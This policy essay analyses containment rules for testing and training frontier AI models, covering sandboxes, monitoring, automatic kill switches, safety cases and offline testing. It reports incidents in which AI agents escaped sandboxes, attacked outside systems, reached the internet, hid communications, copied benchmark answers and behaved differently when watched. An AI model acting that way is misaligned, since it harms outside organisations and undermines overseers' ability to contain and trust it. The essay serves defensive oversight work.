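Anthropic's July review found a rate of one harmful run in about 23,500, which allows a rough check against real events. If a test has 100 runs and each carries that risk, about 0.4% of tests will cause harm. This figure replaces both p and h. The $60,000 controls would prevent an average of about $190,000 of harm per test if the loss were $50 million, but only about $19,000 if it were $5 million. The cheaper controls would prevent more harm than they cost in both cases. This estimate is crude because the harmful runs came from only three incidents, and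 a model that attacks a real company in one run may well do so again in the next. The review also missed the January breach.

The loss, L, is the hardest figure to estimate. The known harm from the 2026 cases, such as malicious software on 15 systems, looks closer to the lower figure or below it. But L is an average over everything that could happen, and rare disasters can account for most of that average. If 99 out of 100 harmful tests cost $1 million each and the other costs $5 billion, the average is about $51 million. Someone who had seen only a dozen small incidents would probably estimate L at $1 million and conclude that the controls were a waste of money.

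### Weak models, small labs and defensive work

Most models will never break into anything, so a rule that covers all of them will mostly guard against attacks that would not have happened. In the $50 million example, controls break even when 14 of every 15 models are harmless. As with insurance, the waste is an objection only if the developer could easily tell in advance which models were harmless, which it sometimes can. Giving a model a multiple-choice quiz doesn't require an isolated network, and a small model that can't complete basic hacking exercises may need little more than an ordinary container without internet access.

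The burden on small labs and universities is a better objection. A large developer can build one protected environment and use it all year. If it costs $600,000 and the developer runs 100 tests in it, each test costs $6,000. A university group that runs two tests would pay $300,000 for each. Even with a $50 million loss at stake, the group would break even only if the model had a one-in-three chance of being dangerous.

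Biology offers some evidence of what happens when heavy rules apply to everyone. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, reviewed the American rules on "select agents", dangerous pathogens and toxins that laboratories may hold only if they register and meet security requirements. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of researchers reported using research funds for security upgrades. Another study counted papers per million dollars of funding before and after 2002, when Congress tightened the rules. The number fell from 17 to 3 for anthrax and from 14 to 6 for Ebola.

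The rules can't explain all of this, because output also fell from 26 papers to 17 for a bacterium the rules did not cover. Allowing for that general decline, the cost per paper rose about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. Even these increases may partly reflect a shift towards more expensive work, such as animal studies in high-containment laboratories. Total output and funding rose, and new researchers entered the field, although many did not stay. Morse had co-chaired the committee that designed the original rules, but he reports the complaints in detail. In another survey he cites, 93.4% of investigators thought the government should regulate these agents.

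The comparison is imperfect because the select-agent rules mainly aim to prevent theft and misuse, which makes them more like weight security than test controls. They are still useful evidence about the burden of controls, especially controls that treat every case alike. In 2005 the government applied the same controls to every agent on the list, although the agents differed greatly in how dangerous they were. An advisory board recommended in 2009 that the government shorten or stratify the list, and a 2010 presidential order led to stricter requirements for a top tier of 13 agents, out of 65 on the list when Morse wrote. Researchers also had to satisfy several authorities. According to *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*, agencies including the Department of Defense had added stricter programmes of their own.

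A rule for AI tests could have tiers from the start, with light requirements for academics who test weak models or use a commercial model with its deployment safeguards on. Small labs could also share a protected environment, although the breaches at Irregular show the danger of sharing one.

Controls can also make people careless. In the worked example, controls that prevent 90% of the harm cut the risk from a dangerous model from 2% to 0.2% per test. If testers trust the controls so much that they run ten times as many tests, or give the agent ten times as many chances to do damage, the total risk returns to its original level. Anthropic and Irregular both relied on isolation that did not exist. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, warned in TechTarget against confusing a model's built-in safeguards with real enforcement. The best response is to test the controls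 before relying on them, as OpenAI's framework suggests with its canary evaluations. This adds to the cost, but without it a developer has no good estimate of r.

The objection that could most easily overturn the calculation is that controls delay defensive research. Defenders use the same abilities as attackers, and a model that finds unknown flaws can help a software maker repair them. With a loss of $50 million, controls are worth at most $900,000 per test, even if the model is certainly dangerous. If they delayed a test by a week and that week exposed defenders to $1 million of attacks, they would do more harm than good. Morse recounts that two scientists raised a similar worry in biology, arguing that restrictions on pathogens might hinder work on countermeasures and leave society more vulnerable to attack.

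But a test that measures a model's hacking ability doesn't usually fix anything by itself, so defenders lose time only if a late result delays a tool they are waiting for. Basic controls also take time mainly to set up, and after that each test needs only a short check. The objection is much stronger against measures that stop all testing for weeks. The breaches led to stoppages at Anthropic and OpenAI, so a developer that cares about speed has its own reason to prevent breaches. Mickens, who wants regulation, warned in the Harvard Gazette against being "unnecessarily restrictive", and a short list of inexpensive controls seems compatible with that advice.

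### The comparison with nuclear research

People who want AI developers to act before they have proof often cite nuclear research. In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), the physicist and AI safety campaigner Max Tegmark urged companies to copy the safety calculations made before the first nuclear test, in 1945. Physicists had to consider whether the explosion might cause a catastrophe far beyond the test site, and they could not safely find out by trying it. Tegmark said he had made a comparable calculation for highly advanced AI and found a 90% probability that it would pose an existential threat.

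The physicists could base their answer on measured properties of matter. No comparable theory predicts what a model will do when someone gives it tools and a hard task, so a figure such as 90% depends heavily on assumptions. Tegmark was also talking about the release of "all-powerful systems", a very different case from a hacking test on a model of unknown strength. His example supports the modest principle that whoever runs a dangerous experiment should estimate the risk beforehand, but it doesn't show how to make a reliable estimate for AI.

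Controls on nuclear materials are an even poorer guide. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that nuclear technology depends on scarce raw materials from a few places, while anyone with a trained model can copy it. The strategic value of AI also increases gradually, whereas a country crosses a clear line when it acquires its first nuclear weapon. These arguments concern the spread of weapons, not laboratory safety, but they suggest why a nuclear-style threshold is hard to define for AI, since a model becomes more dangerous gradually and may pass any chosen level between two tests.

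### What biologists did in 1975

Early research on recombinant DNA is a closer match to dangerous-capability testing than METR's example of work on dangerous pathogens, because the first scientists to combine DNA from different species did not know what they would produce. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called for a pause in some of these experiments, and the following year scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume them.

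They faced the same circularity as AI testers. *Trust in Science* quotes Philippe Kourilsky, who attended the conference and asked how anyone could discover the real hazards without experimenting and so "without taking a minimum of risk". According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, much of the early work was also done by biochemists, who had less experience with biological risks than microbiologists. AI researchers who run hacking tests without security engineers alongside them are in a similar position.

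*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that scientists treat containment as an essential part of an experiment's design and match it as closely as possible to the estimated risk. They should start with greater protection and could adjust it as they learned more. Most experiments could go ahead on these terms.

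The statement described four levels of containment. The lowest required little more than lab coats, no eating or drinking in the laboratory, and prompt disinfection. The highest required air locks, negative air pressure, and showers for everyone leaving. The conference assigned experiments to levels by the source of the DNA and what the scientist planned to do with it, so nobody had to make an organism and measure its danger before choosing a level. DNA from warm-blooded animals might carry hidden viruses, so scientists had to keep it under moderate-risk containment in weakened host bacteria. Once they had fully characterised a piece of it and judged it harmless, they could move it to a lower level.

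The biologists began with protection and removed it after finding evidence of safety, which reverses the usual order of a capability threshold. They also kept the burden on routine work low, because the lowest level consisted mostly of good habits. For AI testing, checking that a test machine is offline and giving each run its own login would be reasonable equivalents.

Some details of the statement also apply to AI. Berg and colleagues thought large experiments riskier than small ones and wanted scientists to put off any that used more than 10 litres of culture to make potentially harmful products. An AI rule could similarly require stronger containment for a test with a thousand agents than for a test with one. Participants at the conference also deferred experiments with DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, because they judged no existing containment good enough. A developer might reach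 the same conclusion about a test on an exceptionally capable model.

Still, the two cases differ in important ways. The biologists relied mainly on weakened bacteria that would probably die if they escaped the laboratory. The nearest equivalent in a model is perhaps refusal training, which testers deliberately reduce when they test for dangerous capabilities. The barriers around the model then have to provide nearly all the protection. Even for biology, Berg and colleagues did not consider physical barriers sufficient, and they told scientists who relied on weakened organisms to test those organisms rigorously first.

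The other difference is that an AI agent can look for a way out, whereas a microbe escapes through an accident or a careless worker. The safety of a well-built laboratory therefore depends little on how sophisticated the experiment is. But an agent can examine its surroundings and attack their weakest part, so a sandbox that holds one model may fail to hold its successor. Developers can set basic controls before they know a model's ability, but they can only know whether those controls are still adequate by testing them against each new model.

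## Controls tied to the activity or the stage of development

The scientists at Asilomar chose a level of containment based on the planned experiment, before anyone knew how dangerous the resulting organism would be. AI developers can do something similar, because a capability threshold is only one possible trigger for test controls. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on several others since July.

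### Four alternatives to a capability threshold

An activity trigger requires a control based on what a model is about to do, such as run code it has written or work on a hacking task. The developer can tell from the test plan whether the trigger applies, without knowing how capable the model is. However, the activity is hard to define. A trigger for "cyber work" would miss an ordinary task in which an agent starts hacking on its own initiative, and one for "running model-written code" would cover a lot of harmless research.

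A stage trigger takes effect at a point in a model's development, such as before a training run continues or before staff start using the model. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, early policies typically tied tests to stages, calling for them before deployment, during training and after deployment. A stage trigger for test controls would also require protections to be in place before the model moves to the next stage. This sets a fixed time for someone to check, but the model can change between checks.

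A comparison trigger applies once a new model matches or exceeds an earlier one. The developer has to decide only whether the new model is at least as strong as one it already knows, not whether an ability counts as "severe". It can also use a proxy for ability, such as the computing power used in training, which it can measure without testing the model.

According to the forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework*, OpenAI's 2023 draft framework called for tests at least every time effective training compute doubled, while Anthropic's policy at the time allowed a fourfold increase between tests. If a new model used eight times as much compute as its predecessor, OpenAI's rule would require three rounds of tests and Anthropic's only one. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* favoured the shorter interval because one important ability had fully emerged over a fivefold increase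 in compute and another might emerge over a threefold one.

An incident trigger brings in controls after something has gone wrong. It needs no forecast, and the evidence is hard to dispute, but by then outsiders have already borne the risk. It also works only if someone notices the incident. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar wrote that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught its breaches.

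### What OpenAI required after July

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident by immediately pausing jobs based on the activity they involved. It stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one to decide which could resume.

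Its two-week training pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards good results. When the tasks involve tools, the model acts much as it does in a hacking test and can reach outsiders in the same ways.

On 18 August OpenAI announced lasting requirements, which combine several triggers:

- Any job that executes model-written or other untrusted code needs a stronger sandbox. So does software that a model's output could compromise.
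- All reinforcement learning and tests with tools need monitoring if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, which OpenAI by then thought might be Critical, monitoring covers every use of tools.
- The strictest security rules apply to Astra, to specialised cyber models and to all other cyber-related work.

OpenAI said its changes were not solely a response to the breach, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The special rules for Astra support this claim, since they depend on a capability rating.

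The rule on cyber work fills much of the gap in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which had required safeguards against severe harm during development only for Critical models. Testing on ExploitGym, the benchmark in use during the July breach, would now fall under the strictest rules regardless of OpenAI's assessment of the model being tested.

Basing the monitoring requirement on a comparison with Sol protects outsiders less well, because a slightly weaker model can use tools in training without compulsory monitoring. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that broke into an outside system in January was probably weaker than Sol, so OpenAI might not have had to monitor a similar model under this rule. The strict isolation for cyber work would still have applied.

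Monitoring is expensive, which gives OpenAI a practical reason to concentrate it on stronger models. OpenAI estimated the cost at roughly 20%, with large differences between jobs. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* makes clear that this is a share of the inference compute being monitored (the computing used to run models rather than update them), not of OpenAI's total computing spending. If the monitored jobs made up a quarter of all inference, total inference compute would rise by 5%. A test that used $30,000 of computing would cost about $6,000 to monitor, the same as the cheaper controls in the worked example above.

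Isolation takes more engineering time and causes more delay. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and on 18 August a significant number of Astra jobs were still on hold until engineers could move them to safer environments. But breaches are expensive too. Experts told Fortune (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026) that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. If monitoring costs 20% as much as the computing it covers, even $4 million would pay for monitoring $20 million worth of computing.

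### Anthropic's conditions for testers

Anthropic also paused some work before it wrote new rules. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It also suspended its riskier training environments, the sets of tasks, tools and graders used in reinforcement learning, for several weeks. By 31 August the cyber tests were running again, but some training environments were still suspended pending a manual review or a better monitor.

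Anthropic asks outside testers to meet certain conditions whenever they use their own environment to run cyber tests on an unreleased model with reduced safeguards, however capable the model is. By default, the sandbox has no internet access, and the tester should verify this before every test. The tester should also have the model try to escape the sandbox, offline and under close supervision, and confirm that each task has a solution.

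Each prompt should state the permitted targets and actions, and give limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access". In the earlier breaches, Claude had received a false description of this kind, and Anthropic thinks this may have led the model to doubt that the systems it saw were real.

Anthropic also automated the decision to stop a run. In its own tests, a classifier checks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's August system alerted staff, who were expected to pause the run themselves, and this difference became important in September. Anthropic had to modify its classifier for use in training, because a model trained on rewards might also learn to evade it.

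These rules covered evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all", which Anthropic conceded its earlier security work had missed. In April, the company had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy because of Claude Mythos Preview's abilities and the company's growing use of agents. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. During this work on Anthropic's own network, its models attacked outsiders from a contractor's network.

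Also in April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks, and allowed each flagged one back into training only after someone had fixed it. This control was tied to a stage of development, but it applied to the training material instead of the model. It was imperfect because reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

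Anthropic has some evidence that faulty training tasks can make a model dangerous to outsiders. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible, and in simulations that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' infrastructure. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several released models. The experiment supports checking tasks before training, but it can't show how much such checks would have helped in the real breaches.

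Checks on the finished model are less reassuring, because a stage trigger that relies on an audit will miss whatever the audit doesn't test for. Anthropic admitted in September that its pre-release audits had not warned of misconduct this severe. It has since added a badly configured hacking task with no permitted solution, similar to the conditions in which its models went wrong.

It is less clear how far Google and Meta have changed their rules. If Irregular applies Anthropic's conditions to all its clients, Google and Meta will benefit too, but they can't count on that unless they demand the same conditions themselves.

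### The incident of 20 September

On 20 September, during training on an information-search task, an OpenAI model got past the restrictions meant to keep it offline and sent questions to a public chatbot. According to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026), this was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had reported since announcing its new rules, and it suggested that the August measures were insufficient.

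The measures improved detection. The alert that Business Today described came within 15 minutes, whereas in July OpenAI took nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own models. But the September run continued for about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, which accounted for about 90% of the delay.

NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* confirms that the automatic stop OpenAI expected never came. But the August rules did not depend on one. They required staff to pause the activity unless they could dismiss a highest-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert had that priority, the run lasted five times as long as the rule allowed. An automatic stop that doesn't work can be worse than none, because people may take the continuing run as a sign that nothing is wrong.

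The fast detection may not have been typical either. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI found other similar cases, and that its monitors had not given all of them the expected severity. Some assessments wrongly treated an agent's failure to get the information it wanted as evidence that it had not reached the outside.

A rule limited to cyber work would not have covered this run, because the task was an ordinary search. The rule on model-written code did apply, because the agent could run code. It is therefore safer to base an activity trigger on what an agent can do in its environment than on the subject of its task.

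OpenAI had a safety case for the run, but one of its assumptions was wrong. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," the company said, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI also assumed in the safety case that monitoring would detect any successful attempt, and in this instance it did. In August, OpenAI had said it designed its network controls so that a single compromise would not be enough to reach the internet. This environment evidently lacked that protection, because after the incident OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access.

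OpenAI ended the run and then decided to stop all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October with the models offline, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days, which matches the time from the incident to the restart. OpenAI did not resume training the model involved, although the training had correctly penalised the behaviour.

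The gap in the network restrictions could have affected other runs, and an agent with a different aim might have done real damage, so there was a case for stopping work for eleven days even though the incident involved only a few questions to a chatbot. Kahn also reported that Transluce, an AI research firm, had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not replied to his questions about this.

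### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The paper is dated 28 September, three days before training resumed.

Safety cases come from safety-critical industries, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties them to the decision to deploy a system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to development, including training. A safety case is harder to make during development than for a finished product, because the model keeps changing after its developers write the argument. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

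*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes several checks that the guidelines place on the team that wants to train. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a newly discovered problem might invalidate the safety case, OpenAI must start a plan to pause every affected run.

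The individual vetoes are stronger than the process in the Preparedness Framework, which lets leadership reject the safety committee's advice. But everyone with a veto still works for a company that wants the run to go ahead. OpenAI tries to counter this by making safety part of the performance reviews of those in charge.

Under one of the new rules, as 卜 describes it, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. This would not have solved the problem of 20 September, when someone acknowledged the alert within minutes and the run went on anyway. The pause would need to depend on someone resolving the alert, not just acknowledging it.

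The guidelines also covered only reinforcement learning and left out internal and external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Hacking tests could again have fit neither category. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure whether the guidelines would be enough but thought full implementation would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of existing practice.

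### The November rules

In November OpenAI extended the requirement to tests. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now link to an approved safety case, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). The rule is part of Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Each job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room before producing output. Once Control Room marks a job as stopped, the model can produce no more output for it.

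OpenAI's *Control Room* reports a maximum delay of 35 seconds from the decision to intervene. The monitoring system can order the stop itself, so a run no longer has to continue while people decide what to do. If Control Room fails, the models also stop. But stopping a model can only prevent further output. It would not have removed the malicious package Claude Mythos 5 had already published, for example, so monitoring still has to catch a dangerous action early.

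On 18 November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* organised these measures into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. During research, when OpenAI is less sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. Once staff or customers use the model, it has access to more systems, and OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the surrounding software.

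In May 2026, OpenAI's governance framework applied its risk process to models deployed externally, and only in some cases to internal use. The November scheme starts much earlier in development and treats research as a danger to outsiders. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continuously attack the research environment.

David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee who helped draft the Preparedness Framework, doubts that rules like these are enough. In People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*, he argues that labs need the redundancy and slow planning of a nuclear power plant, so that an occasional human error doesn't lead to disaster. The confusion on 20 September supports his view, since a rule for pausing already existed. OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors may help show whether staff follow the new rules, though thezvi's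 *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the agreements as a weaker version of an earlier pledge.

According to reports on 1 December, OpenAI made a further proposal that partly returns to capability thresholds. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to exceed a set limit. OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, along with other tests. A developer can measure perplexity without giving the model any tools, so the measurement itself puts no outsider at risk.

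But perplexity is a poor guide to hacking ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and that laboratories can't easily compare their figures. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures.

The proposal is partly an attempt to spread the burden of caution across laboratories. OpenAI said its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any security incident.

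### Four hard cases

The table applies a simple version of each trigger. The activity rule requires isolation and monitoring whenever a model can run code or use the internet. The stage rule requires an approved safety case before training, testing or internal use begins or continues. The comparison rule requires isolation and monitoring for any model at least as capable as Sol, and the incident rule requires a pause after a containment failure.

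| Case | Activity | Stage | Comparison | Incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model with full internet access | Applies from the first run | Applies, unless the rule covers only frontier models | Does not apply | Applies only after a failure that someone notices |
| Strong model without tools | Does not apply | Applies, but the safety case is easy to make | Applies, with little benefit to outsiders | Unlikely to apply |
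| Strong model tested by a contractor | Applies if the developer makes it a condition of access | Applies if outside tests count as a stage | Applies if the rule covers outside tests | Depends on the contractor and developer telling each other |
| Model that gains ability midway through training | Already applies if the training uses tools | Applies at the next review | Applies after the next measurement | Applies only after a failure that someone notices |

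The case of the weak model is the clearest argument against relying on comparisons. Before Anthropic's January breach, for example, an activity rule would have required someone to check the connection. The rule would also burden many harmless experiments, which is acceptable if the required controls take as little effort as setting up an offline container and a separate login.

The activity rule rightly doesn't apply to the strong model without tools, because text that nobody executes can't attack anyone. The model may still need security against weight theft, and deployment safeguards if people can ask it for help with an attack, but isolating it would add little. A comparison rule without an exception for such models would waste money. OpenAI avoided this in August by applying its monitoring rule only to work that involves tools.

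Tests by contractors were the weakest point in 2026. A developer's internal rules don't apply on a contractor's machines unless the contract says so. Anthropic's conditions are a good model because partners must accept them to test the unreleased version. The developer should still check that partners follow them.

Rules based on periodic checks work least well when a model improves midway through training. If a developer reviews a run every two weeks and the model gains a dangerous ability at a random point between reviews, it will train for a week on average under controls meant for a weaker model. OpenAI faced this problem in August with Astra, which was still in development.

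An activity rule avoids this delay because it requires isolation from the start, but a sandbox that was adequate at the beginning of the run may not contain the model by the end. The developer still needs to test the model as it trains, preferably by having recent versions attack a copy of their own sandbox under supervision. If one escapes, the run should stop until engineers have fixed the sandbox, whether or not the model has crossed a capability threshold.

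## Should cyber-capable models be tested offline by default?

On 13 October 2026, hundreds of researchers published an open letter calling on organisations to disconnect from the internet, at least initially, AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Stuart Russell, author of a leading AI textbook. David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, said the drafters had first talked to people in both AI and security (Riehl, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

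Reports differ on how many people signed. On the day of publication, NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* reported more than 200 signatories, while Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reported about 400, from 34 countries. The list then grew. Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) counted 406 signatures on 14 October, dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* later counted 463, and InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) gave the latest count, 499, on 19 October.

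### What the signatories want

The letter makes three recommendations, which dpa-AFX printed in full. First, organisations that develop, deploy or test "cyber-capable" models should immediately adopt high-assurance containment (containment with strong evidence that it works) and "initially default to air gapping" the models. Second, governments and experts should help set up an international body to write standards for methods that allow more access than an air gap and keep a record of containment failures. Third, organisations should have to report those failures to the body, and the public should eventually learn of them.

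Under the letter's proposal, testers would start with an air gap and could relax it once standards exist for safer connected testing. dpa-AFX's headline gave the condition as "until they are proven safe", but the letter does not require that proof. According to InfoCom, the signatories also want developers to limit what models that stay connected may do, because nobody can yet predict their behaviour well.

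*Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes the letter's signatories, who described some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" and said stronger sandboxes and procedures could have prevented them. Arab48 reported that Toby Walsh, a signatory and AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said separating the test environment and giving the systems fewer permissions could have stopped some of the breaches.

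The charge fits the misconfigured tests at Irregular better than OpenAI's July test, which did have a barrier.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and not existential risks from AI, according to Reuters. He and the signatories hold similar views about the cause. If poor engineering let the models out, better isolation is the obvious fix, whatever one believes about AI's long-term dangers.

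### Physical air gaps and logical isolation

In a physical air gap, no cable or wireless link connects the machines to an outside network, and people carry data in and out by hand. In logical isolation, the machines stay physically connected, but software blocks the traffic.

It is unclear which of these the signatories want. NDTV reported that models should be "physically cut off", while dpa-AFX defined air gapping as physical or logical isolation. The best evidence is a sentence from the letter quoted in *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (Karadeglija, 2026). It recommends "strong sandboxing mechanisms including airgapping (disconnecting from the internet)". Logical isolation could satisfy that wording if it blocks every route to the internet. Whether it would also count as high-assurance depends on how well it has held up under attack.

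The arrangements in use or under discussion in 2026 range from no separation to a complete physical gap.

| Arrangement | What separates the model from the internet | How it can fail | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open internet | Nothing | There is no barrier to fail | AISI's July test |
| Access through an intermediary | A server that fetches permitted material | A flaw in the server | OpenAI's tests before the Hugging Face breach |
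| Logical isolation | Layers of software that block all outside traffic | A wrong setting, or a flaw in each layer | OpenAI's frontier training since 1 October |
| One-way link | A device that lets data travel in only one direction | Faulty installation | The data diode that Jason Keirstead described |
| Physical air gap | The absence of any link | Someone plugs in a cable or carries a harmful file across | The separated data centres that Steven Adler described |

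On 23 October, ten days after the letter, OpenAI announced that it currently trains its frontier models without live internet access. The models practise searching, browsing and using applications in what OpenAI calls an "offline world", a large store of indexed web pages. OpenAI lists three barriers: sandboxes that restrict what the model may do, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computer, and network perimeters that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. All three are forms of logical isolation, and OpenAI has not physically disconnected its data centres.

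OpenAI tested its barriers by having teams of agents attack them, using its models with the strongest hacking abilities. The agents escaped from virtual machines and found hidden ways to communicate with each other, and OpenAI used these findings to strengthen its defences. According to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This is encouraging because an agent could break one layer and still be offline. But the statement doesn't rule out a route that was difficult to use or that the monitors would have noticed.

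OpenAI now requires a boundary that holds even against "sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it", according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*. Physically disconnecting test machines from outside networks would come closer to meeting that requirement. It would also have prevented the unauthorised access of 20 September, which OpenAI attributed to a misconfiguration, because a wrong setting can't connect a machine that has no link to the outside.

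Testing offline by default would be a practical burden. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that researchers would essentially have to move into data centres "in Iowa or somewhere around the world". UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* reports that he called this a huge overhead and doubted that the security benefit would justify it for a company acting alone. An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI had complained in September about how often people asked why the company couldn't simply disconnect its models. He explained that training runs need many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers constantly build and change the environments. Even so, he considered sandboxing a tractable problem, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*.

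Adler was talking about whole data centres. A hacking test needs much less computing power than a frontier training run, so a developer could probably keep a small group of machines physically separate for its riskiest tests and use logical isolation for everything else. Copying the model onto those machines would give thieves one more copy to steal, though not one they could reach over the internet. Adler's point about acting alone also supports a common rule, since a burden shared by every laboratory puts none of them at a disadvantage.

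### What each kind of test loses offline

The main objection to an offline default is that isolation can make test results inaccurate. An isolated test can understate a model's ability, because a real attacker would download tools and look things up. The results can also misrepresent how the model would behave in real use, because an agent may act differently when its surroundings appear artificial.

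How serious this is depends on the test.

| Test | What it loses offline | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice quiz | Nothing, unless the model may search the web | Stored reference pages |
| Capture-the-flag challenge | Public hacking tools and documentation | Tools installed beforehand, stored documentation |
| Writing an exploit | Little, if the target software runs on the test machine | Local copies of software packages |
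| Simulated company network | Research on real companies and the choice of any tool on the internet | Invented company websites, a large set of tools |
| Human uplift study | Little, if the model only answers questions | Volunteers who search the web on separate computers |
| Test of conduct towards real people and services | Most of what it is meant to measure | Simulated people and websites, a partial substitute |

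So for most tests of hacking ability, the loss from testing offline is modest, and a tester can make up much of it by preparing better, though that may take considerable work. An agent with internet access will sometimes choose a tool that the tester wouldn't have thought to install, and without that tool its offline score will be too low. AISI kept its July test online partly for this reason.

Testing a model offline can also make its score more accurate. InfoCom describes a case in which Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got past the limits of a test environment and copied the answers from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A score obtained that way is weak evidence of hacking skill. Real attackers can look up general information, but not the solution to a flaw that nobody has described yet. Testers can keep the model offline so that it can't find the solutions,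 and still give it a stored library of the general knowledge an attacker would have.

Behaviour is harder to measure offline. Anthropic's replays of its breaches suggest that a model may hold back once it has clear evidence that its target is real, so an obviously artificial test might make a model look more reckless than it would be outside the test. The test could also make a model look safer, if the model behaves well because it suspects that someone is watching. Because the direction of the error is uncertain, testers can't easily allow for it with a safety margin.

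That is a good reason to want some evidence from realistic conditions, but a much weaker reason to connect a test of ability to the internet, since such a test measures what the model can do when told to attack.

### Simulated networks, stored content and staged access

The most established reply to this objection is to test models on a simulated network. The main thing missing from AISI's simulated network, The Last Ones, is defenders who fight back, and AISI can simulate those too without connecting the network to anything outside it.

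Stored content can supply the information a model would otherwise get online. IANS reports that OpenAI acknowledges a live connection is useful for teaching a model to browse. But OpenAI considers one unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", a phrase quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. "Most" allows for exceptions, and the most likely are tests of how a model behaves on the live web. Stored pages also can't react to an agent, so it can read a saved copy of a forum but can't find out how a member would answer its message unless someone has simulated the member as well.

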